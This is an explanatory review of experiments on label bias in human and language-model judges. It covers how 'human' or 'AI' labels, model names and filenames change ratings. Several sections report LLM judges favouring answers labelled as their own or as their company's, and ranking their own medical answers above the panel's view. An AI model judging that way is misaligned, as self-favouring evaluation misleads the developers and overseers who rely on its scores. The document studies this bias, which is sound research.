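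Haverals and Martin calculate their confidence intervals as if every choice were independent. But each person made five choices, and each model judged the same pair three times, so the true uncertainty is larger. The models probably still show more bias than people, because all 13 were more biased than people were on average. On Cohen's h, a standardised difference between two percentages, people scored 0.28, while the models ranged from 0.40 (Llama 4 Maverick) to 1.50 (GPT-3.5 Turbo).

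The follow-up shows that the models' bias was not specific to GPT-4's writing. The bias ranged from −6.7 to 70 points across pairings of judge and writer, but the average stayed between 23.6 and 27.1 points whichever model was left out.

### Was it Queneau's name?

The labels in the main experiment were "Human-written, by Queneau (transl. Wright)" and "AI-generated, written by GPT-4", so some of the bias could come from Queneau's reputation.

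When Haverals and Martin retested the models with plain labels, the bias towards the human label was about the same size, so it doesn't require a famous name. It was also similar when the labels favoured the machine ("written by an award-winning AI" against "written by a human").

The new labels were never tried on people. Some of the 13.7 points may therefore come from participants who had heard of Queneau, or who were impressed that somebody had translated him. If so, people's bias under plain labels would be smaller, and the gap between people and models would be wider than the experiment suggests.

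The models may also have seen *Exercises in Style* during training, and so could have recognised a swapped label as false. There is little sign that recognition helped Queneau, since the models chose his passages only about half the time without labels.

### How the models' explanations changed

Wright's Cockney passage is full of phonetic spellings, whereas GPT-4's relies on words such as "bloke" and "geezer". Models chose GPT-4's passage in 9 of 39 runs when the labels were true and in 35 of 39 when they were swapped. People's choices between the same two passages shifted by only 11.6 points. The models also wrote a short explanation after each choice. Mistral Medium 3 described GPT-4's passage as "standard English with occasional slang" when the label named GPT-4, and as "more natural and less forced" when the label named a human.

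In the follow-up, Haverals and Martin compared 5,846 pairs of judgments in which the same model saw the same two passages, first with true labels and then with swapped ones. The model changed its choice in 32.5% of these pairs. Since the AI-written passages gained 25.8 points overall from the swap, the model must have chosen the passage labeled human both times in about 29% of pairs, and the passage labeled AI both times in about 3%. The 3% is a rough estimate of how often a choice changed for reasons unrelated to any preference for human authors.

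Haverals and Martin had three language models sort the arguments in these explanations into six types. When a judge discussed whether the passages obeyed a formal rule under both sets of labels, its argument favored a different passage under each set 30.1% of the time. The rate was 13.1% for arguments about originality and 9.0% for arguments about clarity. When the favored passage changed, the argument nearly always favored whichever passage had the human label.

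The models wrote these explanations after choosing, so they may not describe how the models chose. A developer who reads a judge's reasons to check for bias could find a plausible literary argument whether or not the judge is biased. Rerunning the comparison with the labels swapped is a better check.

### Trust in health answers

Sun and colleagues had 40 people, nearly all under 35, and eight language models rate answers to health questions. Health professionals wrote some of the answers and GPT-4o wrote the rest. Each person read 12 answers and rated them from 1 to 5 on items such as credibility and objectivity. The researchers averaged these ratings into a trust score.

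| People's average trust score | Human label | AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written answers | 3.67 | 3.56 |
| AI-written answers | 3.92 | 3.78 |

These averages fit a model in which a rating is the answer's quality plus a label effect. The human label adds 0.11 points to the human-written answers and 0.14 to the AI-written ones, so the label effect averages about 0.13 and barely depends on who wrote the answer. The AI-written answers score 0.25 points higher than the human-written ones under the human label and 0.22 higher under the AI label, so the effect of the true source averages about 0.24.

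Under true labels, the AI-written answers score only 0.11 higher than the human-written ones (3.78 against 3.67), because the label effect cancels about half of the true-source effect. Under swapped labels, the two effects add together, and the AI-written answers score 0.36 higher.

The paper's results table and text contradict each other on which effect is larger. The table lists effects of 0.35 standard deviations for the true source (p < 0.001) and 0.23 for the label (p = 0.01). In the text, the source effect is the smaller one (p = 0.024), and the label effect is 0.39 (p < 0.001). The averages support the table. Given a standard deviation of about 0.63 for individual scores, they imply effects of roughly 0.37 for the source and 0.20 for the label.

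The paper also reports the labels inconsistently. They are "Human Authored" and "AI-Generated" in the description of the design, but "Human Professionals" and "Artificial Intelligence" in the technical appendix. If participants saw the word "professionals", some of the extra trust may have been trust in professionals rather than in people in general.

All eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, also gave higher ratings under the human label, and the difference was statistically significant for most of them. Like the people, the models rated the AI-written answers higher than the human-written ones. Sun and colleagues show the models' averages in a chart but don't give the numbers, so readers can't tell from this experiment whether models or people are more biased.

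Only the models saw the placebo label, "TAG". Their ratings under it were closer to those under the human label than to those under the AI label, so their bias looks more like an AI penalty than a human premium. This evidence is tentative because, as with unlabelled text, a model may assume that a professional wrote the answer.

### What gaze and attention can show

Sun and colleagues tracked participants' eyes as they read. Participants looked more at the label when it named a human author, and more at the answer when the label named an AI. The researchers think people read more critically when they saw the AI label and relied on the human label as a shortcut.

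That is plausible, but the researchers varied the labels rather than where people looked. Reading less of an answer may have led people to trust it more, trusting it may have led them to read less, or the label may have caused both separately.

The researchers then looked for something similar inside six open models. A language model divides its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Its attention weights control how much it draws on each token at a given step. Sun and colleagues took the weights from the model's last layer as it produced its rating, and calculated an average for the label and for the answer:

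attention density = total attention on the region / number of tokens in the region

They then took the logarithm of the label's density divided by the answer's. The result was above zero for every model, so tokens in the label received more attention on average than tokens in the answer. The ratio was higher for the human label than for the AI label.

A label can be "dominant" on this measure even when the answer receives more attention in total. Suppose a 10-token label receives 2% of the attention and a 300-token answer receives 30%, fifteen times as much. The densities are 0.2% and 0.1% per token, so the label is dominant, with a log ratio of log 2, or about 0.69.

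The placebo results are another reason for caution. The placebo label, "TAG", often received the most attention of the three labels but did not produce the highest ratings, so a model can attend to a label without rating the answer higher.

Sun and colleagues also measured how uncertain the models were about each score. They used entropy, which is calculated from the probability p that the model gives to each score from 1 to 5:

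entropy = −Σ p log p

Entropy is zero when the model puts all the probability on one score, and about 1.61 when it spreads the probability evenly over all five. It was highest under the AI label and similar under the other two, which matches the pattern in the ratings. But the AI label also lowered the ratings, and a model that would otherwise give nearly full marks can spread its probability more widely when it moves down the scale. The uncertainty might therefore be a side effect of the lower score rather than a cause of it.

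Sun and colleagues acknowledge that gaze, attention and entropy only correlate with the label effect. They suggest removing the label's tokens or moving them, then checking whether attention and ratings change together. If they did, that would be stronger evidence that attention affects the ratings.

### Bad arguments under a human label

Nahar and colleagues tested whether labels affect people's ability to notice a mistake. They asked 505 people in the US to rate how logical comments on news stories were, on a scale from 1 to 5. Each person rated 32 comments, half of which contained a fallacy, such as arguing that a practice must be right because it is traditional.

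Each participant was told at the start that all the comments came from a human, an AI, a human with AI assistance or an AI with human assistance, or was told nothing. People with AI assistance had written all the comments, whatever participants were told. GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were given the same information and rated the same comments.

| Average rating for logic | No label | Human label | AI label |
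|---|---|---|---|
| People, flawed comments | 2.40 | 3.35 | 2.53 |
| People, sound comments | 3.87 | 3.77 | 3.81 |
| GPT-5.2, flawed comments | 2.72 | 2.83 | 2.58 |
| GPT-5.2, sound comments | 3.52 | 3.50 | 3.23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, flawed comments | 2.33 | 2.41 | 2.29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, sound comments | 3.67 | 3.67 | 3.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, flawed comments | 2.20 | 2.22 | 2.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, sound comments | 2.94 | 3.00 | 2.67 |

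People rated flawed comments almost a full point higher under the human label than with no label, but the label made no significant difference to sound comments. Because the label's effect depended almost entirely on whether the comment was flawed, the average gap of 0.39 points between the human and AI labels doesn't accurately describe either kind of comment.

The experiment also tests a prediction from research on algorithm aversion, that people will punish the same mistake more when they think a machine made it. As predicted, a fallacy lowered a comment's rating by 1.28 points under the AI label and by only 0.42 under the human label. But it lowered the rating by 1.47 points with no label, so people were unusually lenient towards humans rather than unusually harsh on AI.

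That leniency extended to flawed comments attributed to "a human with AI assistance", which averaged 3.37, but not to those attributed to "an AI with human assistance", which averaged 2.59. When Nahar and colleagues asked participants how they thought the comments had been written, those in the first group tended to describe human ideas polished by AI, while those in the second described AI ideas checked by a human. People seem to care about who came up with the ideas, which may be why Raj's readers, who were told only that a person had used an AI model, gave no credit for the person's involvement.

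The effect on flawed comments is surprisingly large. The 0.82-point gap between the human and AI labels is more than six times the label effect that Sun and colleagues measured in people, also on a 5-point scale. Oddly, people who saw no label rated flawed comments much like people who saw the AI label. Their ratings can't be explained as a mixture of the two labelled ratings unless most of them assumed that AI had written ordinary-looking news comments. Someone should replicate this experiment before anyone relies on the exact numbers.

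### Were the models really unaffected?

Nahar and colleagues conclude that source-label bias in judging fallacies is mainly a human problem. None of the three models' ratings differed significantly between the human and AI labels. But the ratings in the table were higher under the human label in all six comparisons, by 0.04 to 0.33 points. The average gap was 0.20 points, larger than the 0.13 that Sun and colleagues found in people and called a robust effect.

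The models also leaned toward the human label when Nahar and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning or told the model that it was an expert in logic. Including the ordinary prompt, the human label had the higher average in all 18 combinations of model, prompt and type of comment. These are not 18 independent tests, because the comments were the same each time, but a model with no bias would still be unlikely to produce this pattern.

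In the tests of different prompts, only one comparison between labelling conditions was significant. When Claude reasoned step by step, it rated sound comments lower under the AI label than with no label (p = 0.01). The paper's text gives the two averages as 2.94 and 3.21, but its table lists those figures under the ordinary prompt. The table's averages for step-by-step reasoning are 2.35 and 2.92, a gap of 0.57 rather than 0.27.

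The models' preference for human-labelled answers comes mostly from the AI label. Averaged over the six rows for models, the AI label lowered ratings by 0.16 points compared with no label, while the human label raised them by 0.04. This agrees with the placebo test by Sun and colleagues, in which the AI label also seemed to lower models' ratings more than the human label raised them.

People were much more biased than models about flawed comments, but not about sound ones. Models rated sound comments an average of 0.27 points higher with a human label than with an AI label, while people rated them 0.04 points lower. A developer who chose model judges because they seem unaffected by labels could therefore get slightly low scores for good answers labelled as AI-written.

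### A rule that anyone can check

One of Queneau's exercises, the lipogram, bans the letter "e". Wright's translation follows the rule, while GPT-4's version breaks it nine times. These mistakes are easier to verify than a subtle fallacy.

Models nevertheless chose GPT-4's version more often when it was labeled as human-written, in 23 of 36 runs with swapped labels compared with 11 of 38 with true labels. GPT-4o Mini even wrongly praised the passage for leaving out the letter "e" throughout. Language models are bad at tasks involving individual letters, partly because they process tokens instead, so some may not have detected the mistake.

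People moved in the opposite direction. Under true labels, 12 of 31 chose the version that broke the rule, compared with 6 of 33 under swapped labels. Haverals and Martin think people held to the rule whoever the author was. That may be right, but a difference this large could arise by chance about 6% of the time, and over a third of people under true labels chose the version that broke the rule. The lipogram widened the gap between people and models more than any other exercise, though models would still have been 2.3 times as biased as people without it.

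The lipogram and fallacy results suggest that a human label makes judges more likely to overlook mistakes that take work to find. Anyone who knows the rule can spot an "e", especially with a correct passage alongside for comparison. Finding a fallacy requires thinking through the argument, and people may not bother if they already trust the author. This is only a reasonable guess, since only about 30 people judged the lipogram under each set of labels.

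### Saying they trust humans, betting on algorithms

A judge can also show bias by relying on one source more than another. Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026), in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, adapted two classic experiments on algorithm aversion for language models. They recruited no new human participants, so they could compare the models only with earlier human results.

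The first experiment followed Castelo's work on how trust depends on the task. In mid-2024, eight language models rated their trust in a human expert and an algorithm from 1 to 100 for 27 tasks, from flying a plane to recommending music. All eight rated the human higher on average, by 5 to 31 points. Five rated the human higher on every task, whereas Castelo's participants had done so on 77% of tasks. Calling the algorithm an "LLM agent" widened the gap, and calling it an expert narrowed it.

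The second experiment followed Dietvorst's, in which people bet on a forecaster. The models saw ten past predictions by a human expert and ten by an algorithm, along with the outcomes. One forecaster was right 90% of the time and the other 50%. The models then had to bet an imaginary $100 on one of them. The expert and the algorithm were each better in half of the trials, so a good judge would have chosen each about equally often.

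The models favoured the algorithm, betting on it 69.9% of the time when the task was to predict students' performance. When Bo and colleagues described both forecasters as algorithms, the models did not consistently choose either one, so the words "human" and "algorithm" seem to have caused the difference.

Bo and colleagues repeated both experiments in January 2026 with six newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their regression results imply the following chances that a model would bet on the better forecaster in a typical task.

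| Chance of betting on the better forecaster | When it is the human | When it is the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller models, 2024 | 31% | 78% |
| Larger models, 2024 | 68% | 97% |
| Smaller models, 2026 | 93% | 98% |
| Larger models, 2026 | 96% | Over 99% |

The smaller models of 2024 usually bet on the algorithm even when the human forecaster was better. By 2026, models rarely made this mistake, and their remaining preference for the algorithm was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). The models had become better at judging track records, so the label had less influence on their bets.

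Their stated trust changed too. The average gap between trust ratings for the human and the algorithm was close to zero for the newer models, and only GPT-5's gap, which favoured the algorithm, was significant. All six gave the algorithm the higher rating more often than chance. Bo and colleagues suggest that training data may now contain more favourable opinions of AI, but they did not test this.

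The two 2024 experiments differed in both the question asked and the information given to the models, so either could explain why the models' trust ratings appear to contradict their bets. The models had no track records when they rated their trust, but had 20 past predictions when they placed their bets. Asking for trust ratings with the records and bets without them would show whether the question or the information made the difference.

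Dietvorst's participants became less willing to bet on an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, while the 2024 models bet on one despite its mistakes. This doesn't prove that people and models react in opposite ways, because most of Dietvorst's participants were choosing between the algorithm and themselves. Confidence in their own forecasts could have influenced that choice, but it isn't a factor when a model chooses between a cardiologist and an algorithm.

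### Why the experiments disagree about who is more biased

The table shows how much the human label helped in each comparison. A negative figure means that the AI label did better.

| What the judge had to do | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Taste: choose the better imitation of a style | 13.7-point attribution bias | 34.3-point attribution bias |
| Trust: rate health answers | 0.13 rating points | Positive, but no figure given |
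| Error: rate the logic of flawed comments | 0.82 rating points | 0.14 rating points |
| Error: rate the logic of sound comments | −0.04 rating points | 0.27 rating points |
| Reliance: bet on a forecaster | Not tested | Algorithm favoured, less so by 2026 |

Differences between models can't explain much of this. Nahar and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and so did Sun and colleagues. Haverals and Martin included much older models, but even without GPT-3.5 Turbo, the most biased, the others were on average 2.4 times as biased as people.

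The way the judges answered matters more. Haverals and Martin had them choose between two passages that seemed about equally good, with both labels in view, so a slight preference for human authors can decide many of the choices. That preference shifts the vote count more when the judge is consistent, because an inconsistent judge will often vote against it. If people are less consistent than models, their votes would shift less even if they cared about the label just as much. Nahar's judges scored one comment at a time, so a slight preference could only move a score by a fraction of a point.

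People and models may also use labels differently. Several findings suggest that people read less carefully when they know or trust the source. Participants in the style experiment decided in about 90 seconds with labels and 116 seconds without. Nahar's participants finished about three minutes sooner when the label gave a human the main role. Sun's participants looked less at the answer itself when it had the human label.

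Nahar's participants could recognise bad arguments. Without labels, they rated sound comments 1.47 points above flawed ones, a larger gap than in any of the three models' ratings. Under the human label the gap shrank to 0.42, where participants seem not to have looked for fallacies they were able to find.

A model judge processes the whole answer whatever the label says, so skipped reading can't explain its bias. It seems more likely that the judge lowers its rating because the label names an AI, which would explain why Nahar's models marked down sound comments as well as flawed ones. Haverals and Martin suggest that models learn to prefer human work from criticism of AI in their training data and from RLHF, which rewards them for agreeing with people. None of these experiments compared models before and after RLHF, so how much RLHF contributes is unknown.

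If people read less carefully when a comment is labeled as written by a human, paying them for each fallacy they find should reduce their bias. Warning a model judge that some comments contain fallacies should make less difference, because it has already read every comment.

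## Model judges told that they or a rival model wrote the answer

A label can also name the model judge as the answer's author. If the judge then favours its own work, the cause may be the label or the text itself. Hiding the author's name removes only the label's influence.

In one experiment, labels clearly changed the judges' ratings, but without labels the judges did not favor their own answers on average. In another, judges strongly favored their own answers without labels, and showing them the models' names barely changed this. The most likely reason for the difference is that only the second experiment let judges read the models' writing.

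### What can look like self-preference

A model judge may prefer its own answers because they are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) tested this on tasks with verifiable answers. Stronger models preferred their own answers more, but much of that preference was justified. Unjustified preference remained mainly on questions the judge had answered badly.

Even undeserved preference may have nothing to do with authorship. A model that can't solve a maths problem may also be unable to recognise a wrong solution, whoever wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, therefore took questions on which the judge's own answer was the worse of two. They measured how likely the judge was to vote for it, then replaced it with another model's inferior answer to the same question and measured again:

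self-preference = P(vote for own inferior answer) − P(vote for another model's inferior answer)

On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers an average 35.5% chance of winning its vote, only 0.3 percentage points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. Qwen2.5 72B gave its own wrong answers a 62.0% chance, 19.3 points more than it gave other models'. Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained after subtracting the chance given to other models' wrong answers. Most of the judges were small or are now old, and the average doesn't show exceptions like Qwen. If some of the other models came from the judge's own family, the subtraction would also have removed any preference for a style the family shares.

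One of two competing explanations for the remaining preference is familiarity. A judge may favour text whose tokens it considers probable, as it would those in its own writing. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) sets up a test of this by recording the probability each judge assigns to each answer's tokens, then checking how much of the judge's preference for its own model family this explains.

The other explanation is self-recognition, in which a judge favours a text because it recognises the text as its own. *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two answers they had written. Models tended to pick the better answer, and they did worse than chance when the other answer came from a much stronger model. How often a model correctly identified its own text correlated closely with how often it judged that text to be better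 (R² between 0.61 and 0.89, depending on the type of task). Models may therefore identify a text as their own because they rate it highly, rather than rate it highly because they recognise it.

Recognising its own text can still affect which answer a model prefers. After St. Amand and colleagues trained three smaller models to recognise their own text, the models preferred it in paired comparisons more often, by a median of 25 percentage points. But this training might also teach a model to choose its own style whatever the question.

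Self-preference also depends on the task. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) reports little or no self-preference when four models revised their own drafts to meet instructions that a program could check. It describes the bias as clearest when models score or compare free-form text.

### A judging task with no writing style

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had models select story elements instead of writing text. They gave ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, a pool of 200 one-sentence elements, each describing an event, character, setting or style. Each model selected 20 elements as the most useful for a single story, and did this 30 times. The same ten models then judged all 300 selections with the source hidden.

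The judges scored each selection from 1 to 7 on originality, coherence, "dimensionality" (how much the elements depend on one another) and "tellability" (whether they add up to a story worth telling). Each judge scored each selection three times, with the elements in a new order each time.

All the selections came from the same set of prewritten sentences, so none had its author's writing style. But the models chose differently enough that a simple classifier, which compared each selection with the five most similar ones, identified the model that made it 50.7% of the time, against 10% for random guessing. So a judge could in principle have recognised its own selections.

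Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections a higher average score than other models' selections. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 4.88 against 3.79, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. Chae and colleagues therefore fitted an equation that adjusts for how generous each judge is and how good each model's selections are:

score = average + judge's generosity + selector's quality + quality of this selection + β × own + noise

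Here "own" is 1 if the judge made the selection and 0 otherwise, so β measures self-preference. With all ten judges, β was 0.181. Without Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, it was 0.003, with a 95% confidence interval of −0.05 to 0.06. Those two judges barely distinguished between selections, giving one of two adjacent scores at least 81% of the time on every quality.

A judge that can't tell good selections from bad ones can easily look biased towards its own. Suppose the other judges give one model's selections a 4 and everyone else's a 5, while that model gives every selection a 6. It scores its own selections 2 points higher than the other judges do, but everyone else's only 1 point higher. The equation would count the extra point as self-preference, although the model has only failed to score its worse selections lower. Something like this probably happened with the two excluded judges.

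Individual judges may have been biased even though the average was near zero. When Chae and colleagues let β differ between judges, it varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.41, and the interval for the average across all ten judges was −0.08 to 0.44. The much narrower interval for eight judges comes from an equation that assumes they all share the same bias. Chae and colleagues therefore found no evidence of a general self-preference, but their results don't rule out a fairly large one.

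### "Your own selection" and "another language model"

In the second experiment, Chae and colleagues made 40 pairs of selections for each judge. Each pair had one of the judge's own selections and one from another model, and the judge had given the two nearly equal blind scores. The prompt labelled each selection either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", and each label was false half the time. Judges saw one selection at a time and no model names.

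| Average score from 1 to 7 | "Your own selection" | "Another language model" |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's own selections | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Other models' selections | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label changed the score by 0.42 or 0.43 points, and the true source changed it by 0.01 or 0.02. If a judge had inflated its own selections in the blind round, the matching would have paired them with better selections from other models, and the scores would still have come out level. The small source effect is therefore not further evidence against self-preference.

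The label mattered most for dimensionality (0.57) and originality (0.53), and less for tellability (0.32) and coherence (0.29). When Chae and colleagues compared the labelled scores with the blind ones, the direction of the label's effect also varied between judges.

| Change from the judge's blind scores | "Your own selection" | "Another language model" |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.44 | +0.10 (not significant) |
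| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.30 | −0.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.28 | −0.02 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +0.18 | −0.44 |
| Kimi K2.6 | +0.15 | −0.39 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | +0.13 | −0.52 |
| Grok 4.3 | +0.13 | −0.20 |
| Mistral Large 3 | +0.08 | −0.27 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.02 (not significant) | −0.34 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.19 | −0.38 |

All ten judges scored selections higher when they were labeled "your own" than when they were labeled "another language model". Six judges both raised their scores for "your own" and lowered them for "another language model". Averaged over the ten judges, the "your own" label raised scores by 0.15 points and the other label lowered them by 0.28, so about two thirds of the gap looks like a penalty for other models' work.

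That split is less certain than the total. In Chae and colleagues' published example prompts, only the labelled version states that the elements were chosen as the most useful for one story. This extra information could have moved scores under both labels. The label "another language model" also identifies the selector as an AI, and the models Sun and Nahar tested gave lower ratings to text with an AI label. Some of the penalty may therefore be for AI work in general rather than for a rival's work. A label such as "someone else's selection" would help separate these two effects.

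The label effect also appeared with real writing. The ten models wrote 90 research proposals, and a model that wasn't among the judges rewrote them all in a similar style. On scales from 1 to 10, labelling a proposal as the judge's own raised its scores by 0.20 overall, 0.24 for novelty and 0.21 for excitement. The overall effect is about 2% of the scale, compared with 7% for the story elements.

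Feasibility ratings moved in the opposite direction, falling by 0.12 points when judges were told that they had written the proposals themselves. A judge that finds an idea more novel may also expect it to be harder to carry out, in which case the label changes how the judge reads a proposal rather than simply making it more generous. But the p-value is 0.016 and the paper tests five ratings, so the result would not be significant after a simple correction for multiple comparisons.

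### Model names and their reputations

Chae and colleagues left out model names because a name also carries a reputation. Saraf and colleagues used them, and their results show how hard it is to tell a judge's preference for itself from its bias for or against a brand. ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote a post of about 200 words for ten titles. Each model then picked the best post for each title and rated every post.

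With true labels, Claude picked its own posts 60% of the time, up from 46.7% without labels. The true labels also raised Claude's share by 15 points when Gemini was the judge and by over 11 points when ChatGPT was. Claude's own increase of 13 points is similar, so it may reflect the reputation of Claude's name among all three models rather than Claude favouring itself.

Gemini's votes are stronger evidence that reputation matters. When posts were labeled correctly, Gemini picked its own only 11% of the time. When ChatGPT's posts were labeled as Claude's, Gemini picked them 60.7% of the time. Its preference for Claude's name was much stronger than any preference it had for its own.

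The exact figures are unreliable. The paper gives the share of Gemini's votes that went to its own posts without labels as 45.3% in one place and 12.0% in another. It also gives conflicting accounts of which posts received some of the votes under false labels, and reports no significance tests. The abstract reports shifts of up to 50 percentage points for picking the best post, but no more than 12 for the ratings.

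*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) separated self-interest from reputation more cleanly, by keeping the names the same and changing which model the judge was told it was. GPT-4o was given a list of positive and negative words and asked to write "GPT" or "Gemini" after each. When told nothing about its identity, it made the choice that favoured GPT for 53% of the words, close to chance. When told that it was ChatGPT, it did so for 94%, and when told that it was Gemini, for 0.2%. The names' reputations were the same each time, so they can't explain the change.

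The effect also appeared when models were told that they were "Kingo", a model that Lehr and colleagues had invented, so it had no reputation. Instructions to be neutral and unbiased hardly reduced the effect.

Pairing words with names is very different from judging an answer, and effects on more realistic decisions were smaller. On a 7-point scale, GPT-4o rated a job candidate who praised GPT 0.18 points higher than one who praised Gemini. When GPT-4o was told that it was Gemini, it rated the candidate who praised GPT 0.07 points lower than the other. Its safety ratings of a medical chatbot changed more. It rated the version running on GPT 0.15 points higher than the other version when told that it was ChatGPT, and 0.55 points lower when told that it was Gemini.

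### Changing only a filename

A label can be as subtle as a filename. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) asked GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon to score the writing in a document from 0 to 10, and changed only the filename. The names included "Document.md", "Document_from_Claude.md" and versions with ChatGPT, Gemini and two human names.

Popov wrote all four documents in the first study himself, so no judge could favour its own style. Each judge scored every document 152 times under each filename, for a total of 10,944 scores. Naming an AI model instead of a person or nobody changed scores by only 0.1 to 0.2 points on average, lowering them for two judges and raising them for Sonnet. The table shows how much higher each judge scored a document when the filename named its own company's model instead of a rival's.

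| Own model's name against rivals' names | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching assignment | +0.03 | −0.09 | +0.07 |
| Book extract | −0.14 | −0.56 | +0.04 |
| Article on chess | −0.02 | −0.49 | +0.03 |
| Exam answer | −0.01 | +0.75 | +0.05 |
| Average | −0.04 | −0.10 | +0.05 |

Sonnet's average of −0.10 describes only the teaching assignment well. The effect of the label in the filename depends mostly on the document.

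The average is also weak evidence about other documents. Its reported standard error of 0.02 reflects only how consistently Sonnet scored these four texts. The standard error is about 0.30 if the texts are treated as a sample of all the documents Sonnet might judge. Reducing that figure substantially would take more texts, since rescoring the same four would have little effect.

The large effects may come partly from Sonnet reusing a few scores. Three values (3.5, 4.5 and 5.8) made up 76% of its replies. The exam answer averaged 3.56 with a neutral filename (standard deviation 0.22) and 4.25 with Claude's name in the filename (standard deviation 0.42). This is close to what would happen if Sonnet always gave the answer either 3.5 or 4.5, and Claude's name raised the chance of 4.5 from 6% to 75%. A small bias can therefore have a large effect on the average score of a document that falls between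 two of Sonnet's usual scores. This doesn't explain why Claude's name raised one document's score and lowered others.

The effect of a name also depends on how the document reaches the judge. The software Popov used removed the names of uploaded files, so the judges saw each filename as part of the prompt. In a small check with the exam answer, Claude's name raised Sonnet's score by 0.69 points through that software. When Popov ran the same test through Claude's own tools, the name barely changed the score of pasted text and lowered the score of an uploaded file by 0.28 points.

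For the second study, three models wrote texts for 30 briefs, such as an essay on Brexit or a plan for a week of student meals. Each judge scored each of these 90 texts 12 times under each of eight filenames, for a total of 25,920 scores. This let Popov compare a judge's preference for its own company's writing with its preference for its own company's name.

| Points on a scale from 0 to 10 | Own writing, neutral filename | Own name against rivals' names, on own writing |
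|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +0.34 | +0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −0.28 | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Gemini 4 Argon | +0.55 | +0.16 |

The first column adjusts for how strict each judge is and how highly the other judges rated each writer. Every judge's scores depended more on the writing than on the name attached to it. Sonnet scored its own company's writing lower than expected, so judges don't always favor their own company's writing, even when they can see its style.

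Popov also estimated how much of the filename effect was the same for every text:

consistent share = variance of average label effects / (variance of average label effects + variance specific to documents)

On the AI-written texts, the share was 64% for Sol, 63% for Gemini and only 18% for Sonnet. The shares were similar for the four human texts, so these document-specific effects occur with both kinds of writing. A journal that screens papers with a judge like Sonnet could find an average label effect near zero and still treat individual authors unequally.

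### Naming the models behind medical answers

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* found the strongest self-preference without labels. Eight recent models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answered 620 questions that US physicians had asked in their work. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question from best to worst, without knowing who wrote them. The main measure compares the ranks that different judges gave the same answer:

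rank bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the judge that wrote it

If a judge ranks its own answer third and the other judges rank it fifth on average, the bias is 2 positions. The average bias was 1.22 positions, and all eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest bias, at 2.94, and Qwen 3.8 27B the smallest, at 0.32. Asking judges to rank on overall quality, without a list of criteria, gave almost the same average.

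The measure compares the ranks that different judges give the same answer, so a model gets no credit for writing well. It slightly overstates how far judges move their own answers up. A judge that moves its own answer up by x positions pushes the other seven down by x/7 on average. The gap between the rank an author gives its answer and the rank the other judges give it is therefore x + x/7, and a gap of 1.22 means that judges moved their own answers up by about 1.07 positions.

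Random ranking would not produce this result, because judges would overrate their own weak answers and underrate their strong ones, and these errors would cancel out across the eight models. But a judge might consistently favour one drug, recommending it in its own answer and later giving high ranks to answers that recommend it. That would count as self-preference here even if the judge ignored style. The researchers haven't yet compared the rankings with physicians' judgments, so nobody knows how often the judges were right to disagree with the rest of the panel.

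The researchers then repeated the ranking for 200 of the questions with the models' names shown. The bias fell by 0.094 positions (95% confidence interval 0.040 to 0.148), from 1.24 to 1.15, and no judge became clearly more biased.

Some judges could hardly have ranked their own answers any higher. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of its competitors in the blind round, an average position of about 1.04. The two Qwen judges usually placed their own answers near the bottom and could have moved them up, but seeing the names made no clear difference to their rankings either.

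### Why a label can matter in one experiment and not in another

Chae's results and the medical results seem to conflict on whether judges favour their own work without labels and on whether labels add to that bias.

| Experiment | Could judges see the models' writing? | Self-preference without author labels | Effect of labels on self-preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chae, story elements | No | 0.00 points out of 7, without two judges | +0.43 points |
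| Popov, AI-written texts | Yes | −0.28 to +0.55 points out of 10 | +0.02 to +0.16 points |
| *The Judge Is Not Impartial* | Yes | +1.24 rank positions | −0.09 rank positions |

A difference in materials explains the first disagreement. The medical answers kept each model's wording, layout and reasoning when the names were hidden, while Chae's selections contained only sentences that somebody else had written. Chae and colleagues argue that their blind result counts against familiarity, because a judge should find its own pattern of choices familiar. But if familiarity works through wording, removing the model's own wording should remove the preference, as it did. Their result is therefore compatible with familiarity explaining the medical judges' bias.

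The second disagreement probably comes from how the labels identified the author. "Your own selection" states that the judge is the author, while a name such as GPT-5.6 Sol does so only if the judge connects that name with itself. Lehr and colleagues found that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, given no information about their identity, accepted that they were Claude when a question implied it. The medical judges are much newer and may recognize their own names. But their instructions cast them as "an expert US physician", and the paper doesn't report that any judge was told which of the eight models it was, so the judges may have treated the names mainly as brands.

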